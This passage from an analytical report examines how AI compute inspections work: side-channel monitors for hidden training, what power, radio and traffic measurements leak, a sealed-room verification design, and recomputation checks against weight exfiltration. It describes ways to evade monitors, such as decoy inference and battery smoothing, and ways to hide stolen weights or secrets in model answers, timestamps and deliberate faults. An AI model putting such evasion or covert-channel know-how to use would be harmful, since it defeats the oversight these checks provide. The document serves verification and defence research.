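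The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the windows of prohibited training, including training disguised in five different ways. Kimpson also ran it as a continuous monitor on 188 episodes in which the GPU switched between declared inference and hidden training. It caught all 188, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. One alarm is too few to estimate a rate precisely, but at that rate a thousand separately monitored GPUs would set off about 2,700 false alarms a day. If inspectors resolve alarms by reading code or logs, each false alarm could leak information about the declared work.

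The method also depends on a clean recording of the declared work. Scher and Thiergart suggested that an inspector measure the power draw of some chips while reviewing the code they run, then use the measurement as a signature of approved activity. Kimpson's results show why the review matters. If the recording leaves out idling, the monitor is in alarm for 99.97% of the time the GPU idles, so the mistake is obvious. But if the host secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor can later miss hidden training and still raise no alarm on declared work. The inspector therefore needs independent assurance that the recording is clean, but a code review would reveal far more than measuring the electrical current does.

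### What else is in the recording

A host would want to know what else the inspector could learn from the same recording, but Kimpson's abstract reports no test of this. Its figures describe how well the monitor catches a cheating host and how a bad recording can make it fail.

In Kimpson's setup the inspector receives the current trace itself. If each reading takes 12 bits, a five-second window contains about 12 million bits, whereas the 25 numbers would take 800 bits at 32 bits each and an alarm takes one. About 65 hours of readings would fill as much storage as a model with 70 billion 8-bit weights. The counting bound therefore doesn't rule out any leak, even theft of the weights, and what the inspector could learn depends on what information the current carries.

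Other detection studies have the same gap. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) used a similar coil on the same type of GPU and told training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97% accuracy. They mention that researchers have used such signals to steal architectures and weights, but they do not measure how much their own recordings reveal about the models. The best evidence of how much these signals reveal comes from security researchers who set out to steal such information.

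### Architecture

In the attack closest to Kimpson's setup, Maia, Xiao and colleagues inferred the structure of neural networks from the magnetic field around a GPU's power cable (*Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, 2022). A Rogowski coil responds to the same field, so an honest inspector's sensor would sit where an attacker would want to put one.

In *Peering Inside the Black-Box* (2026), Xiao, Feng and colleagues showed that an attacker can infer a network's architecture from a GPU's radio emissions, without reaching the cable. Their system, ModelSpy, picks up the emissions with equipment that fits in a backpack. Each layer of a network reads and writes memory in its own pattern, which changes the strength of the emissions. Tested on five consumer GPUs with 260 architectures absent from its training data, ModelSpy identified the layers with 97.6% accuracy and estimated their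 settings, such as the number of attention heads, with 94.0% accuracy. A concrete wall made little difference to the results. In tests on one of the GPUs, accuracy on layers was still above 86% at five meters but dropped to 42% at seven.

If an attacker could estimate each of the twenty choices in the earlier 80-bit design with 94% accuracy, and the errors were independent, the chance of getting the entire design right would rise from 1 in 2^80 to 29%. This is a min-entropy leakage of about 78 bits. If the attacker did make mistakes, there would usually be only one or two.

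ModelSpy's tests were far from data center conditions. Xiao and colleagues tested it on one consumer GPU at a time, with models much smaller than today's largest, and did not test models that run across several GPUs. It recognizes only the kinds of layer that were in its training data, so it might miss a truly new design. Its accuracy on layers averaged about 70% when it was trained on one generation of GPU and tested on another. An inspector would have the advantage of being allowed to stand next to the machines, but thousands of machines would be emitting signals at once.

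Software readings may expose architecture too. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, detected training with 98.2% accuracy on nine types of GPU, using nine standard readings taken once a second, including power, temperature and memory use. They call these readings privacy-preserving because collecting them requires no access to weights, training data or code, but that doesn't settle what someone could infer from them. *Energon* (2025) describes an attack that uses only a GPU's power and temperature, two of those nine readings, and needs only an ordinary user's access. It identified a model's family with over 89% accuracy and its main settings with 100% accuracy. Picking from known families is easier than reconstructing an unfamiliar design, and nobody has shown that readings once a second would be enough for it. Still, *Energon* is a good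 reason to test whether the readings preserve privacy before accepting that they do.

The result closest to a real facility also uses telemetry. Tang and Chen (2022), in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, released labeled data center measurements so that others could build workload classifiers to help run such centers more efficiently. According to *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), classifiers trained on telemetry of this kind have reached 95% accuracy at telling AI workloads apart across ten architectures, but the findings may not carry over to the largest models in production.

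The total computation used in training may reveal a model's size, and some agreements would require hosts to disclose that total. *flop around and find out llm training workload size* describes a project to estimate it from side-channel readings while code and data stay hidden. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for every token of training data. If the readings showed 6 × 10^24 operations and an informant said the run used ten trillion tokens, an inspector could calculate that the model has about 100 billion weights.

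Power draw alone gives only a loose estimate of computation. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) points out that the host controls its machines' number formats, clock speeds and idle states, and therefore how many operations it gets from each unit of energy. The inspector sees only the total power. This uncertainty makes hidden computation harder to detect, but it also gives an honest host some protection against an inspector who wants to know the size of its model.

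### Weights

Weights are much harder to recover from physical signals than architecture is. Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026), in *Kraken*, extracted all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer network running on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small Nvidia computer for devices such as robots. They held a probe right above the bare chip, chose the network's inputs, and needed on the order of 100,000 recordings. A model with 70 billion weights has about 240 million times as many weights as they extracted.

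The same team then tried from a distance, with an antenna behind glass, one meter from a consumer GPU running a language model with about a billion weights. They used two million recordings to rank the 5,106 possible values of each of three weights, assuming they already knew the seven weights before each target weight. The correct value ranked first for one weight, fifth for another and twelfth for the third. Horvath and colleagues write that exploiting this is not yet practical. *Guess My Weight* (2026) presents another attack on this scale, which recovers a single 32-bit weight from power measurements.

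In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) explain why attacks that infer weights from a chip's power draw do not scale up easily. The attacker guesses a weight, predicts how the power draw would vary across inputs if the guess were right, and compares the prediction with the measured power draw. This works only if the data vary a lot, but the deeper layers of a network receive less varied data than the first layer. Rounding also makes different guesses produce identical sums, so the attacker cannot tell which guess is right.

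The team simulated an attacker who had perfect, noise-free measurements and needed only to match the original network's accuracy. The attacker needed 5,000 recordings to copy a simple eight-layer network and 20,000 for an eleven-layer one. For a 21-layer network, 200,000 were not enough. With realistic noise, even the first layer took more than ten million. Recovering all of a network's exact weights under realistic conditions remains an open problem, and the networks in these simulations were tiny by current standards.

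So a coil on a power cable is unlikely to give an inspector the weights of a large model, but a host should be less confident in two situations. The first is when a company has adapted a public model. Horvath and colleagues note that companies often do this by changing only a small set of weights, which leaves an attacker far fewer to extract. The second is when the weights are stored in encrypted form, because an inspector might recover the key instead. Under the same perfect conditions, Qaiss and colleagues recovered a full key for AES, the standard encryption method, from fewer than ten recordings. Real equipment is noisier and may have defenses, and a coil on a GPU's power supply may be nowhere near the chip that handles the key. Even so, a host with encrypted weights should worry more about a sensor near that chip than about one near the weights.

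### Training data and the words a model processes

There is less evidence on training data than on weights, architectures or military uses. The closest experiment concerns the words a model reads and writes in use. In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026) placed a magnetic probe next to the processor of a Raspberry Pi 5, a hobbyist computer, while it ran a language model with about a billion weights. After learning from recordings of 50 health and privacy terms, their system identified which of the 50 the model was producing with 97.2% accuracy.

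For words outside that list, the attack ranked the model's whole vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, and the correct token had a median rank of 54. The team also used the recovered signals to reconstruct the general meaning of users' prompts.

The conditions strongly favored the attacker. The computer ran one request at a time at a fixed clock speed, the prompts came from a template, and an electrical trigger marked the start of the relevant computation. A data center GPU usually handles many requests together, and in training it processes large batches of text at once, which should make any single word harder to recover. The experiment shows that an attacker can recover words from physical emissions, but it gives no estimate of how much of a training set an inspector could learn.

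Side channels may expose training data indirectly. Xiao and colleagues argue that an attacker who has stolen a model's architecture can build a closer imitation of the model to practice on, which helps the attacker find out whether a particular person's data were in the training set. Their follow-up experiment instead used the stolen architecture to fool image classifiers. It raised the success rate by about 20 percentage points over attacks that used a mix of standard architectures.

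### Military use

Encrypted network traffic may be enough to reveal whether the armed forces use a cluster. Chatbots usually send their answers piece by piece, so the sizes and timing of the encrypted packets vary with the text. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, trained classifiers to recognize the topic of a conversation from these patterns alone. They tested 28 models from major providers, with one conversation on the target topic for every 10,000 on other subjects. For many of the models, the classifier identified 5–20% of the conversations on sensitive topics such as money laundering, with no false matches.

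A recovery rate of 5% would be enough for an inspector who only wants to know whether such conversations take place. Suppose a classifier recovers 5% of the conversations about missile maintenance and never flags a conversation about anything else. If a military customer has 100 conversations about missile maintenance in a month, the chance of finding at least one is 99.4%. McDonald and Bar Or did not test military topics, and anyone using this method would first have to collect similar conversations to train the classifier.

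Whisper Leak is the most realistic of these attacks because it worked on commercial services and requires only observing encrypted traffic. The network taps in several inspection designs could let an inspector do that. But traffic inside a cluster differs from traffic between one user and a chatbot, and a tap that records many conversations mixed together may reveal less about each.

McDonald and Bar Or tried three defenses: padding packets to random lengths, sending several tokens at a time, and injecting dummy packets. Each made the attack less effective, but none stopped it completely.

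Power draw could also hint at who uses a cluster. Rahman and Tajdari's recordings include scientific simulations, cryptocurrency mining and video rendering as well as AI. With a monitor that can recognize simulations, an inspector might learn that a supposedly civilian AI cluster runs physics workloads at night. That could be reason enough for an intelligence agency to look more closely, though it wouldn't prove weapons research. Neither Rahman and Tajdari's study nor Gargiulo and Kulp's tried to distinguish military from civilian work.

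### How often to measure, and what to average

The parties can choose how detailed the inspector's measurements are. Detecting training seems to require surprisingly little detail. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) considered a single meter on an entire facility's power supply. In a large training run, all the chips compute together and then pause together to exchange results, about once a second, so the facility's power draw rises and falls with them. The team wrote a program that follows this rhythm as it drifts, and tested it on simulated power data.

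| Measurement | Readings per second | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coil on one GPU (Gargiulo and Kulp) | 9.8 million | 96.6% of recordings classified correctly |
| The same | 38,000 | 94.6% |
| Simulated facility meter (Kimpson and colleagues) | 20 | nearly all training detected |
| The same | 2 | nearly all training detected |
| The same | 1 | 33% of training detected |

The attacks on weights and words sampled between 4 million and 20 billion times a second. This suggests, but does not establish, that an inspector could give up most of the detail an attacker needs and still detect training. Attackers use fast equipment when they have it and rarely report the slowest rate that would work. Architecture may be more exposed at low rates, since the standard software readings of power update only tens of times a second.

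Fast signals about a host's model can end up in a slow recording, because taking fewer readings does not by itself remove them. A meter that takes two readings a second will show a pattern that repeats 100.7 times a second as one that repeats 0.7 times a second, much as a wheel in a film can appear to turn slowly. Kimpson and colleagues' program benefits from this effect, because some of the rhythms it detects are too fast for such a meter to record directly.

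Averaging the power over a short time before each reading works better. A half-second average preserves 64% of a once-a-second rhythm but at most 0.6% of a pattern that repeats 100 times a second. In the simulations, a meter using this average still detected 94% of training runs. With a one-second average, detection fell to 32%, because averaging over a full second removes a once-a-second rhythm.

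The slow rhythm itself reveals information, because its speed depends on the size of the model, how much data the chips process in each step and how the host divides the work among them. Kimpson and colleagues' program sorts rhythms into bins, about sixteen of which cover the range they expect for training, so knowing which bin a rhythm falls into can reveal up to 4 bits. These bits depend on several secrets at once, so an inspector can't identify any one secret without already knowing the others. Averaging can't remove these bits without also removing the evidence of training.

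### Adding up thousands of chips

A facility meter measures the total power of all the chips behind it. If 10,000 chips do the same thing at the same moment, their shared pattern grows 10,000-fold, while independent fluctuations grow only 100-fold, the square root of 10,000. Training therefore becomes easier to detect as more chips work in step. Kimpson and colleagues found that the once-a-second rhythm changed a single GPU's power draw by only about 0.4%. In their model of a large run, the draw drops by about 30% whenever the chips pause to communicate.

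A facility meter protects small customers better than it protects the design of the host's main model, because a job's pattern is harder to pick out when it runs on fewer of the chips. Suppose one customer's job runs on ten of the 10,000 chips. Compared with a recording of one chip, the job's pattern is ten times larger but the background fluctuations are 100 times larger, so the inspector would have to average about 100 similar recordings just to bring the pattern level with the background. But if the largest model in the building runs on most of the chips in step, its pattern stands out more clearly than it would on one chip.

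### Why added noise protects both the honest and the dishonest

The host could also ask for random noise in the readings. Suppose training raises a score that the inspector calculates from each window by 5 units, and one of two equally likely design choices raises it by 1 unit. The inspector makes the best guess about each from the average of several windows:

| Noise (standard deviation) | Windows averaged | Correct about training | Correct about the design choice | Maximal leakage about the design choice |
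|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 99.4% | 69% | 0.47 bits |
| 2 | 1 | 89% | 60% | 0.26 bits |
| 2 | 4 | 99.4% | 69% | 0.47 bits |
| 2 | 100 | almost 100% | 99.4% | 0.99 bits |

Doubling the noise lowers both leakage and detection. Independent noise averages out over many windows, as it does over repeated inspections, so four windows restore both to their old values and a hundred reveal the design choice. To protect that choice, the agreement would also have to limit the number of windows, or the meter would have to filter out the part of the signal that carries it.

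Some defenses against theft can also be used to hide training from inspectors. Xiao and colleagues suggest that a host run dummy inference alongside the real model to mask its architecture. Gargiulo and Kulp tested almost the same method, mixing training with decoy inference to hide it. Their original detector caught between 80% and 100% of the training, depending on the model, and at least 99% after they retrained it on other kinds of disguise.

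Batteries between the meter and the chips raise a similar problem because they could completely flatten the rhythm in the power readings. Kimpson and colleagues note that a data center may install them just to reduce strain on the electricity grid. An inspector could put a meter between the battery and the chips, but a meter there could reveal more of what the host wants to keep secret. An agreement would need to say which defenses the host may use, and someone would have to check that the monitor still works when those defenses are on.

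### Plotting detection against leakage

Each of these choices affects both detection and leakage, so a trial should measure both on the same recordings. It could plot one point for each meter setting, with the share of training detected at an agreed false-alarm rate on one axis and the leakage about a particular secret on the other. In the noise example, one window with noise at a standard deviation of 1 gives the point (99.4%, 0.47 bits), and doubling the noise moves it to (89%, 0.26 bits). A better filter might keep detection at 99.4% and cut leakage to 0.1 bits. The parties could use the plot to agree on the detection rate they need and choose the setting that meets it with the least leakage.

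Each secret needs its own curve of detection against leakage, because a setting that hides a small customer's job may expose the main model's architecture. Detection can fall if the host finds a better disguise. In Kimpson and colleagues' simulations, the most effective disguise went undetected for a full day in 13% of runs, though in small-scale tests, training an equally good model with it took 93% more computation. Leakage can rise if someone invents a better attack, so a trial measures only what a particular attacker recovered, and the true amount may be higher.

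Published studies have so far varied one condition at a time. Gargiulo and Kulp report detection at nine sampling rates, and Xiao and colleagues report the accuracy of their theft at different distances, but the two studies used different equipment and models.

A first version of the plot may not require new measurements, because Gargiulo and Kulp have published all their recordings, which cover seventeen open models. A classifier could be trained to identify the model in each recording, separately at each of the nine sampling rates. A random guess would be right 6% of the time. A classifier that was right half the time would show a min-entropy leakage of about 3.1 bits out of a possible 4.1. Four of the models processed less data per step than the others, which might make them easier to recognize, so the analysis would need to correct for this. All seventeen ran on the same GPU, so the result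 would be weak evidence about a secret model on a large cluster, but it would show whether a lower sampling rate reduces leakage faster than it reduces detection.

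## A data center design that caps what the inspector receives

A recording of a chip's power draw gives the inspector millions of bits, and the host has to worry about what they contain. A data center could instead send the inspector only short codes and verdicts, and let the host see every bit that leaves. Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, proposes such a design in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*. The paper is a working draft, and nobody has built the full system, though engineers have tested a few of its components.

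The design assumes the host and the inspector are rival governments, and that each would cheat if it could avoid getting caught. Neither trusts a chip the other made, and Cankaya advises against trying to develop one that both would trust, so each side brings its own computers. The only parts both sides must trust are simple ones that do no computing, such as glass splitters that copy the light in one fiber into two. Either side can examine these in a laboratory.

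### One request from start to finish

Suppose a customer sends a question to a chatbot in the monitored facility. The question and the answer travel over the same fiber cable. The inspector's *network tap*, a device that copies all the traffic on the cable, divides the stream into groups of packets and hashes each group without interpreting its contents. The cable also carries file transfers, staff logins and other customers' traffic, so the question may be hashed together with any of these.

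The tap sends hashes of the traffic to the inspector, and these serve as commitments. A splitter sends a copy of the hashes to the host, which recalculates them from its own record of the traffic and would notice if the tap sent anything except the correct hashes. The host keeps the traffic and lists which hashes cover which files and answers.

Weeks later, the inspector picks some hashes at random, and one of them covers the customer's question. Her request travels over a one-way link into a sealed room on the host's site, where the computers have no other connection to the outside. The check then has five steps:

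1. The host supplies the traffic behind the chosen hashes, its list, and the model and settings that produced the answer.
2. At least three sets of computers receive this data. The host trusts one set, the inspector another and a third party the last. Each set confirms that the traffic matches the hashes and pieces the question and answer back together.
3. Each set reruns the model on the question and checks that it gives the recorded answer.
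4. Each set applies the agreed tests, such as whether the model is on an approved list and whether the answer served a forbidden purpose.
5. The computers compare verdicts. If all of them agree, a short verdict leaves the room and both sides receive it. If they disagree, nothing leaves.

Rerunning a large model takes fast commercial chips, which neither side can fully trust. Each side can use a small, simple computer to send the inputs to the fast chips, hold back the recorded answer, and then compare it with the chips' output. The fast chips can't produce a false match because they never receive the recorded answer.

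If the host has complied, the verdict can repeat the hashes that the inspector picked. If the host has not complied, the verdict can list the hashes of the suspicious data. The tests in step 4 can use any software that both sides accept, including language models restricted to a fixed list of answers. Cankaya cites the American warhead systems CIVET and TRIS as precedents for the room.

Random sampling helps the host limit what it reveals. If 0.1% of records break the rules, a sample of 3,000 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them, however many records there are. By the counting bound, a separate pass or fail for each record could reveal up to 3,000 bits. One combined verdict on the whole sample reveals at most one bit and is just as likely to expose a violation. If the sample failed, the inspector would know that at least one record broke the rules but not which, and finding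 out would require the host to reveal more bits.

### Volume, spare digits and timing

The inspector can't read the traffic from its hashes, but she can count them. If each hash covers a fixed amount of traffic, the count shows how busy the facility is from hour to hour. The host could hide this by sending filler traffic through the tap. The design also lets the host publish a version of its list with general labels, such as "prompt completion" or "file download", to help the inspector choose what to check. These labels would also show her how the facility divides its time.

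In the proposed design, the tap doesn't put timestamps on its hashes, because a message can carry stolen data in any digits that the host can't check. Each side instead records when a hash arrives. Suppose the tap stamped 100,000 hashes a second to the nearest nanosecond, while the host could check the times only to the nearest microsecond. The last three digits could then take any of 1,000 values without the host noticing, which is about 10 bits per hash, or a million bits a second. If the tap had recorded a model with 70 billion 8-bit weights as the host loaded it, the timestamps could carry out all the weights in less than a week.

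A rigged tap could also encode a message in the arrival times of its hashes by delaying some of them. The host therefore passes everything bound for the inspector through its own gateway. The gateway converts the light to an electrical signal and back, which removes anything hidden in the light itself, and then sends the messages on in batches or at random times. The inspector has no reason to trust this gateway, so another splitter returns a copy of the gateway's output to her device, which checks that the messages haven't been changed.

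*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* specifies a tap and gateway of this kind. Some network messages need random numbers, and a side that chose them alone could use them to encode a secret. In this specification, the two sides therefore generate the numbers jointly, using cryptographic commitments.

### Faults on purpose

Comparing verdicts stops the inspector's computer from sending out arbitrary data, but it creates a new leak. The inspector's government could program that computer, which has handled the host's secrets, to give a wrong verdict whenever a certain secret bit is 1. The computers would then disagree, no verdict would leave the room, and the inspector would know from the missing verdict that the bit is 1.

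Cankaya, drawing on earlier work by Yen and Joye, counts this as one bit per fault. The draft says the two sides must agree in advance on a fault rate above which they become suspicious. It does not specify what leakage budget, if any, would be acceptable.

One bit is the right figure for a single check, but over many checks the inspector's government can also choose which ones fail. With *n* checks and at most *k* faults, the pattern of faults can carry up to

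log2 [C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,k)] bits

where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose *i* checks out of *n*.

| Verdicts per year | Faults tolerated | Most that the faults can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | no limit | 1,000 bits |
| 1,000 | 5 | 43 bits |
| 1,000 | 1 | 10 bits |
| 12 | 5 | 11 bits |
| 12 | 1 | 4 bits |

Five faults among 1,000 checks can therefore reveal more than half of the 80-bit architecture in the earlier example. Combining the checks into 12 monthly verdicts cuts the leak to about a quarter, but one genuine malfunction would delay a whole month's results.

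The parties can't set the budget at zero, because computers sometimes fail even when no one is cheating. They should set it slightly above the normal failure rate, as with withheld results in the warhead comparisons, and they would need to run the system for some time to measure that rate.

A majority vote would stop one faulty computer from blocking a verdict. But the host would lose its veto, and the inspector and the third party could together release anything they wanted.

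The design also places the inspector's sensors around the host's servers to detect suspicious signals, and these sensors can send her an alarm. A false alarm at a chosen moment carries information in the same way as a deliberate fault in the sealed room, so it should count against the same budget. Investigating an alarm or a fault could require the host to disclose more, and the draft does not settle how an investigation would work.

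### A physical speed limit

Splitters and gateways control what travels on the cables, but not side channels such as radio waves, sound and signals on power lines. The Shannon–Hartley formula limits how much information any such channel can carry:

C = B · log2(1 + S/N)

Here C is the capacity in bits per second, B is the range of available frequencies in hertz, S is the power of the received signal, and N is the power of the noise at the receiver. With a range of 1,000 hertz and a signal as strong as the noise, the capacity is 1,000 bits per second. If the signal is a hundredth as strong as the noise, the capacity falls to about 14 bits per second. No encoding method can reliably exceed this limit, so the defender doesn't have to predict which method an attacker will use.

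MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) applies the formula to data centers. Shielding weakens the signal and jamming raises the noise. If P is the strongest signal that an attacker could send without getting caught, and a fraction *a* of it passes through the shielding, then

C ≤ B · log2(1 + aP/N)

The signal has to be 22 decibels below the noise, or less than a hundredth of the noise power, to hold the capacity to 1% of B. Holding a channel one billion hertz wide to 1,000 bits per second requires a signal 62 decibels below the noise, or less than a millionth of its power. Some existing enclosures weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion, though MIRI expects that this would be hard to match in enclosures with openings for a data center's cooling and power. P is the hardest number to establish, because it depends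 on what the sensors and searches would miss.

MIRI proposes to tolerate a few thousand bits per second, because defenses that allow this much are far cheaper than defenses that aim for zero. At 5 kilobits per second, copying 70 billion 8-bit weights takes 5.6 × 10^11 / 5,000 = 1.12 × 10^8 seconds, or about three and a half years. Smaller secrets take almost no time:

| Secret | Size in bits | Time at 5 kilobits per second |
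|---|---|---|
| Weights, 70 billion at 8 bits | 5.6 × 10^11 | 3.5 years |
| Encryption key | 256 | 0.05 seconds |
| Architecture, twenty choices | 80 | 0.02 seconds |
| Military use, one fact | 1 | 0.0002 seconds |

Even for weights, the limit has to apply to the whole facility. If each of 100 server groups could leak 5 kilobits per second, someone who collected all of it would have the same model's full weights in 13 days.

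The tolerance makes sense for MIRI's problem, a host that smuggles data past the network taps to run or train models in secret, because a few kilobits per second are of little use for that. The same rate would be far too high in the sealed room, where the inspector's own programmable computers work on the host's weights, training data and customer data. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* warns that even "single-digit bits" of leakage from this room could matter. It adds that the room may hold as few as three racks of servers, which makes extreme caution more practical there than across a whole data center.

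Under the formula, the room's limit of 80 bits in a whole year would require the signal in the same billion-hertz channel to be about 148 decibels below the noise. That is 400 million times weaker than the limit of 1,000 bits per second requires. The parties probably couldn't confirm this by listening for the signal, so they would have to rely on measuring the shielding and keeping receivers away from the room.

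### Rerunning a model to limit what its answers can hide

The host can't close the channel that carries the model's answers to customers. If the inspector's government gained control of one of the host's servers, it could hide stolen weights in ordinary-looking answers and collect them by posing as a customer.

Recomputation can limit this because a model's output can vary less than it seems to. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one using a random number generated from a starting value called a seed. Anyone who has the model, the question and the seed can work out which token should come next and check whether the server sent it.

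The rerun doesn't always match, even when nobody has cheated, because chips round their results and the rounding depends on the order in which they add numbers. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) found that more than 98% of tokens matched, and that the rest usually had only two or three candidates. With 300 tokens of output, the method can distinguish, almost without error, between a model and a version compressed to 4 bits per weight.

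*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) limits theft by checking the tokens in a model's answers. Where the checker would accept any of *k* tokens, a thief's choice among them carries at most log2 k bits. Without a check, a free choice among 128,000 tokens could carry 17 bits. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with 30 billion weights, the check reduced the information that answers could hide to less than 0.5% of the unchecked amount, which would slow a thief down more than 200-fold. At roughly a terabyte of traffic a day, stealing a one-terabyte model would take over 200 days instead of about one. The paper reports its false alarm rate inconsistently, as below 1% in the abstract but 0.01% in the list of contributions.

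The limit holds only if there are no side channels, the logs and the checking computer are trustworthy, and the thief cannot predict which answers the checker will rerun.

The design also protects small secrets poorly. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that about 2% of tokens leave a real choice, typically between two options. They prove a limit of just over 0.02 bits leaked per token if the receiver doesn't know the seed and some other conditions hold. At that rate, leaking the 70-billion-weight model would take 28 trillion tokens, but leaking the 80-bit architecture would take only 4,000, or several pages of text. They call this a very simplified picture and note that an attacker might find questions that leave more choice.

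### When to raise the alarm

Rinberg and colleagues deliberately left open how a security team should combine evidence from many answers. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) tested a rule that raises an alarm at the first token the 2025 method classes as dangerous. The rule went off for nearly every honest stream of answers and never caught a thief who didn't know the seed.

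Their own alarm adds up evidence over time. Its score starts at 1, rises when an answer contains a mismatch that rounding is unlikely to explain, and falls otherwise. The alarm goes off when the score reaches 200. On honest traffic, the chance that it ever goes off is at most 1%, provided that the traffic resembles the answers used to set it up.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested the alarm on streams of 250 answers from four models. It caught every thief who didn't know the seed, typically after 6 to 14 answers. A thief who knows the seed can hide data only where two tokens are nearly tied, so that the changes look like rounding errors. Against this thief, the alarm caught every Qwen3-32B stream that leaked 0.026 bits per token, but it missed every stream that leaked 0.030 from Qwen3-30B-A3B, which produces more mismatches even when no one is hiding data.

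The honest answers from Qwen3-30B-A3B averaged about 280 tokens. At that length, 250 answers could leak about 2,100 bits unnoticed, enough for eight encryption keys. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that limiting leaks to this rate may delay the theft of a whole model but can still allow small secrets to escape.

### Exact recomputation

Honest mismatches give the thief cover, and Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, argues that the host can avoid them. The host has to record five things:

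- the type of chip
- the exact weights
- how it divided the work among chips
- the software versions
- how many requests the chips processed together at each step

With these fixed, repeated runs agreed to the last bit. The exceptions were some compressed models whose software adds numbers in an unpredictable order.

Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates the chips' rounding on ordinary processors, so the computers in the sealed room wouldn't need the same chips as the host. In a test on Qwen3-4B, a small language model, the program reproduced 71 million intermediate values exactly. It imitates only Nvidia chips, and only when they are running finished models. It does not yet cover models that divide their work among specialized sub-networks, which include most of the leading ones.

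If reruns are exact, no one can hide data in a checked answer as false rounding errors. Honest disagreements in the sealed room should also be rarer, so the parties could set a smaller fault budget. But Cankaya points out that the rounding errors in the exact values act as a fingerprint of the host's hardware and software, which helps an inspector check the host's claims. A host that wants to keep its setup confidential would need to make sure these values never leave the room.

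Exact recomputation also can't detect changes to answers that nobody checks. Cankaya calculates that rerunning 3,200 answers gives a 96% chance of catching a host that misreports 0.1% of its records. This would take about 30 server processors running continuously, including the extra work of imitating the chips. Sampling works well against weight theft, because the thief has to alter a huge number of answers, but an 80-bit description of an architecture fits into a single answer. At a facility that handles 17 billion requests a day, the example in Cankaya's system overview, a daily sample of 3,200 would have about a one in five million chance of including that answer.

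### Tests of the components

The inspector's computers in the sealed room will still hold the host's secrets after a check, so the design includes wiping their memory. Amodo Design has begun to test memory wiping, mainly as a way to show that a host isn't hiding data. Its *Memory Wipes* describes a test in which the checker sends a short starting value and the machine fills its memory with numbers calculated from it. The checker then asks for numbers from random locations and allows about a millisecond for each reply. The main processor could compute about 41,000 hashes in that time, but recalculating a missing number would take at least 65,536. A machine that answers in time must therefore have stored the numbers, which leaves no room for anything else.

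The method wiped more than 1,900 of 2,000 megabytes of working memory on a Raspberry Pi, and all of an attached drive. Based on tests on a server with Nvidia H200 chips, Amodo estimates that wiping one tray of a larger GB200 system would take 43 minutes excluding its disks and could take more than 24 hours including them. These figures correct an earlier version that left out part of the security requirement.

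Amodo expects less than one gibibyte per system to survive the wipe. That is a small amount when the aim is to stop a host from keeping a large model, but it could hold the 80-bit architecture 100 million times. A host would be safer if it kept the inspector's computers in the room permanently or destroyed them.

Most of the other parts exist only as plans. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* estimates that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration tap and gateway in a few months. The defenses against side channels come from three weeks of desk research. MIRI estimates that the parts for these defenses would cost 0.1% to 0.5% as much as the servers they surround, and expects that governments would want to build and attack a prototype before relying on them. In a draft, Cankaya still asks readers how to supply the sealed room with power, install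 each side's computers and feed in data without opening new leaks.

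## Zero-knowledge proofs of AI computation

In the sealed-room design, the host has to load its model onto computers the inspector brought. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else, so the host could keep the model on its own machines and send out only the proof. The obstacle has been slowness. As late as February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) described such proofs as thousands of times slower than running the model.

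In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, an open-source prototype that is much faster. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents it mainly as a way for users to check which model answered them, but also as a possible tool for verifying limits on the pace of AI development.

### From weights to proof

Suppose a host wants to show that an approved model wrote a certain answer. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, describes an offline phase, in which the host commits to the weights, and an online phase, in which it proves individual answers. In more detail, proofs of this kind work as follows:

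1. The two sides agree on the calculation to be proved, including the architecture and how to round numbers.
2. The host publishes a commitment to its exact weights.
3. The model answers a question in the ordinary way, and the host keeps a record of both.
4. Later, a program called the prover goes through the calculation again and commits to a record of it.
5. The prover answers random questions about the numbers it has committed to. It gets the questions by hashing its own commitments, so it can't know them until the numbers are fixed, and no inspector has to be there to ask them.
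6. The inspector's program, the verifier, checks the replies and accepts or rejects the proof.

A few random questions are enough because a false calculation is very hard to hide from them. Most of a model's work consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. To check that C is the product of A and B, a verifier can pick a random list of numbers r and test whether

C·r = A·(B·r)

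Multiplying A and B takes a billion multiplications of individual numbers if each matrix has 1,000 rows and columns, but this test takes only three million. If the arithmetic wraps around at a prime number near two billion, a wrong C passes at most about once in two billion tries. Real proof systems use more elaborate tests built on the same idea. The prover hides the matrices behind commitments and mixes random numbers into its replies so that the replies don't reveal the weights.

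Some steps in a model are not multiplications, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. Sun, Li and Zhang (2024), in *zkLLM*, handle these with a table of permitted values that both sides know. If the secret values are S_i and the table entries are T_j, every secret value is in the table exactly when there are counts m_j that make

Σ 1/(X + S_i) = Σ m_j/(X + T_j)

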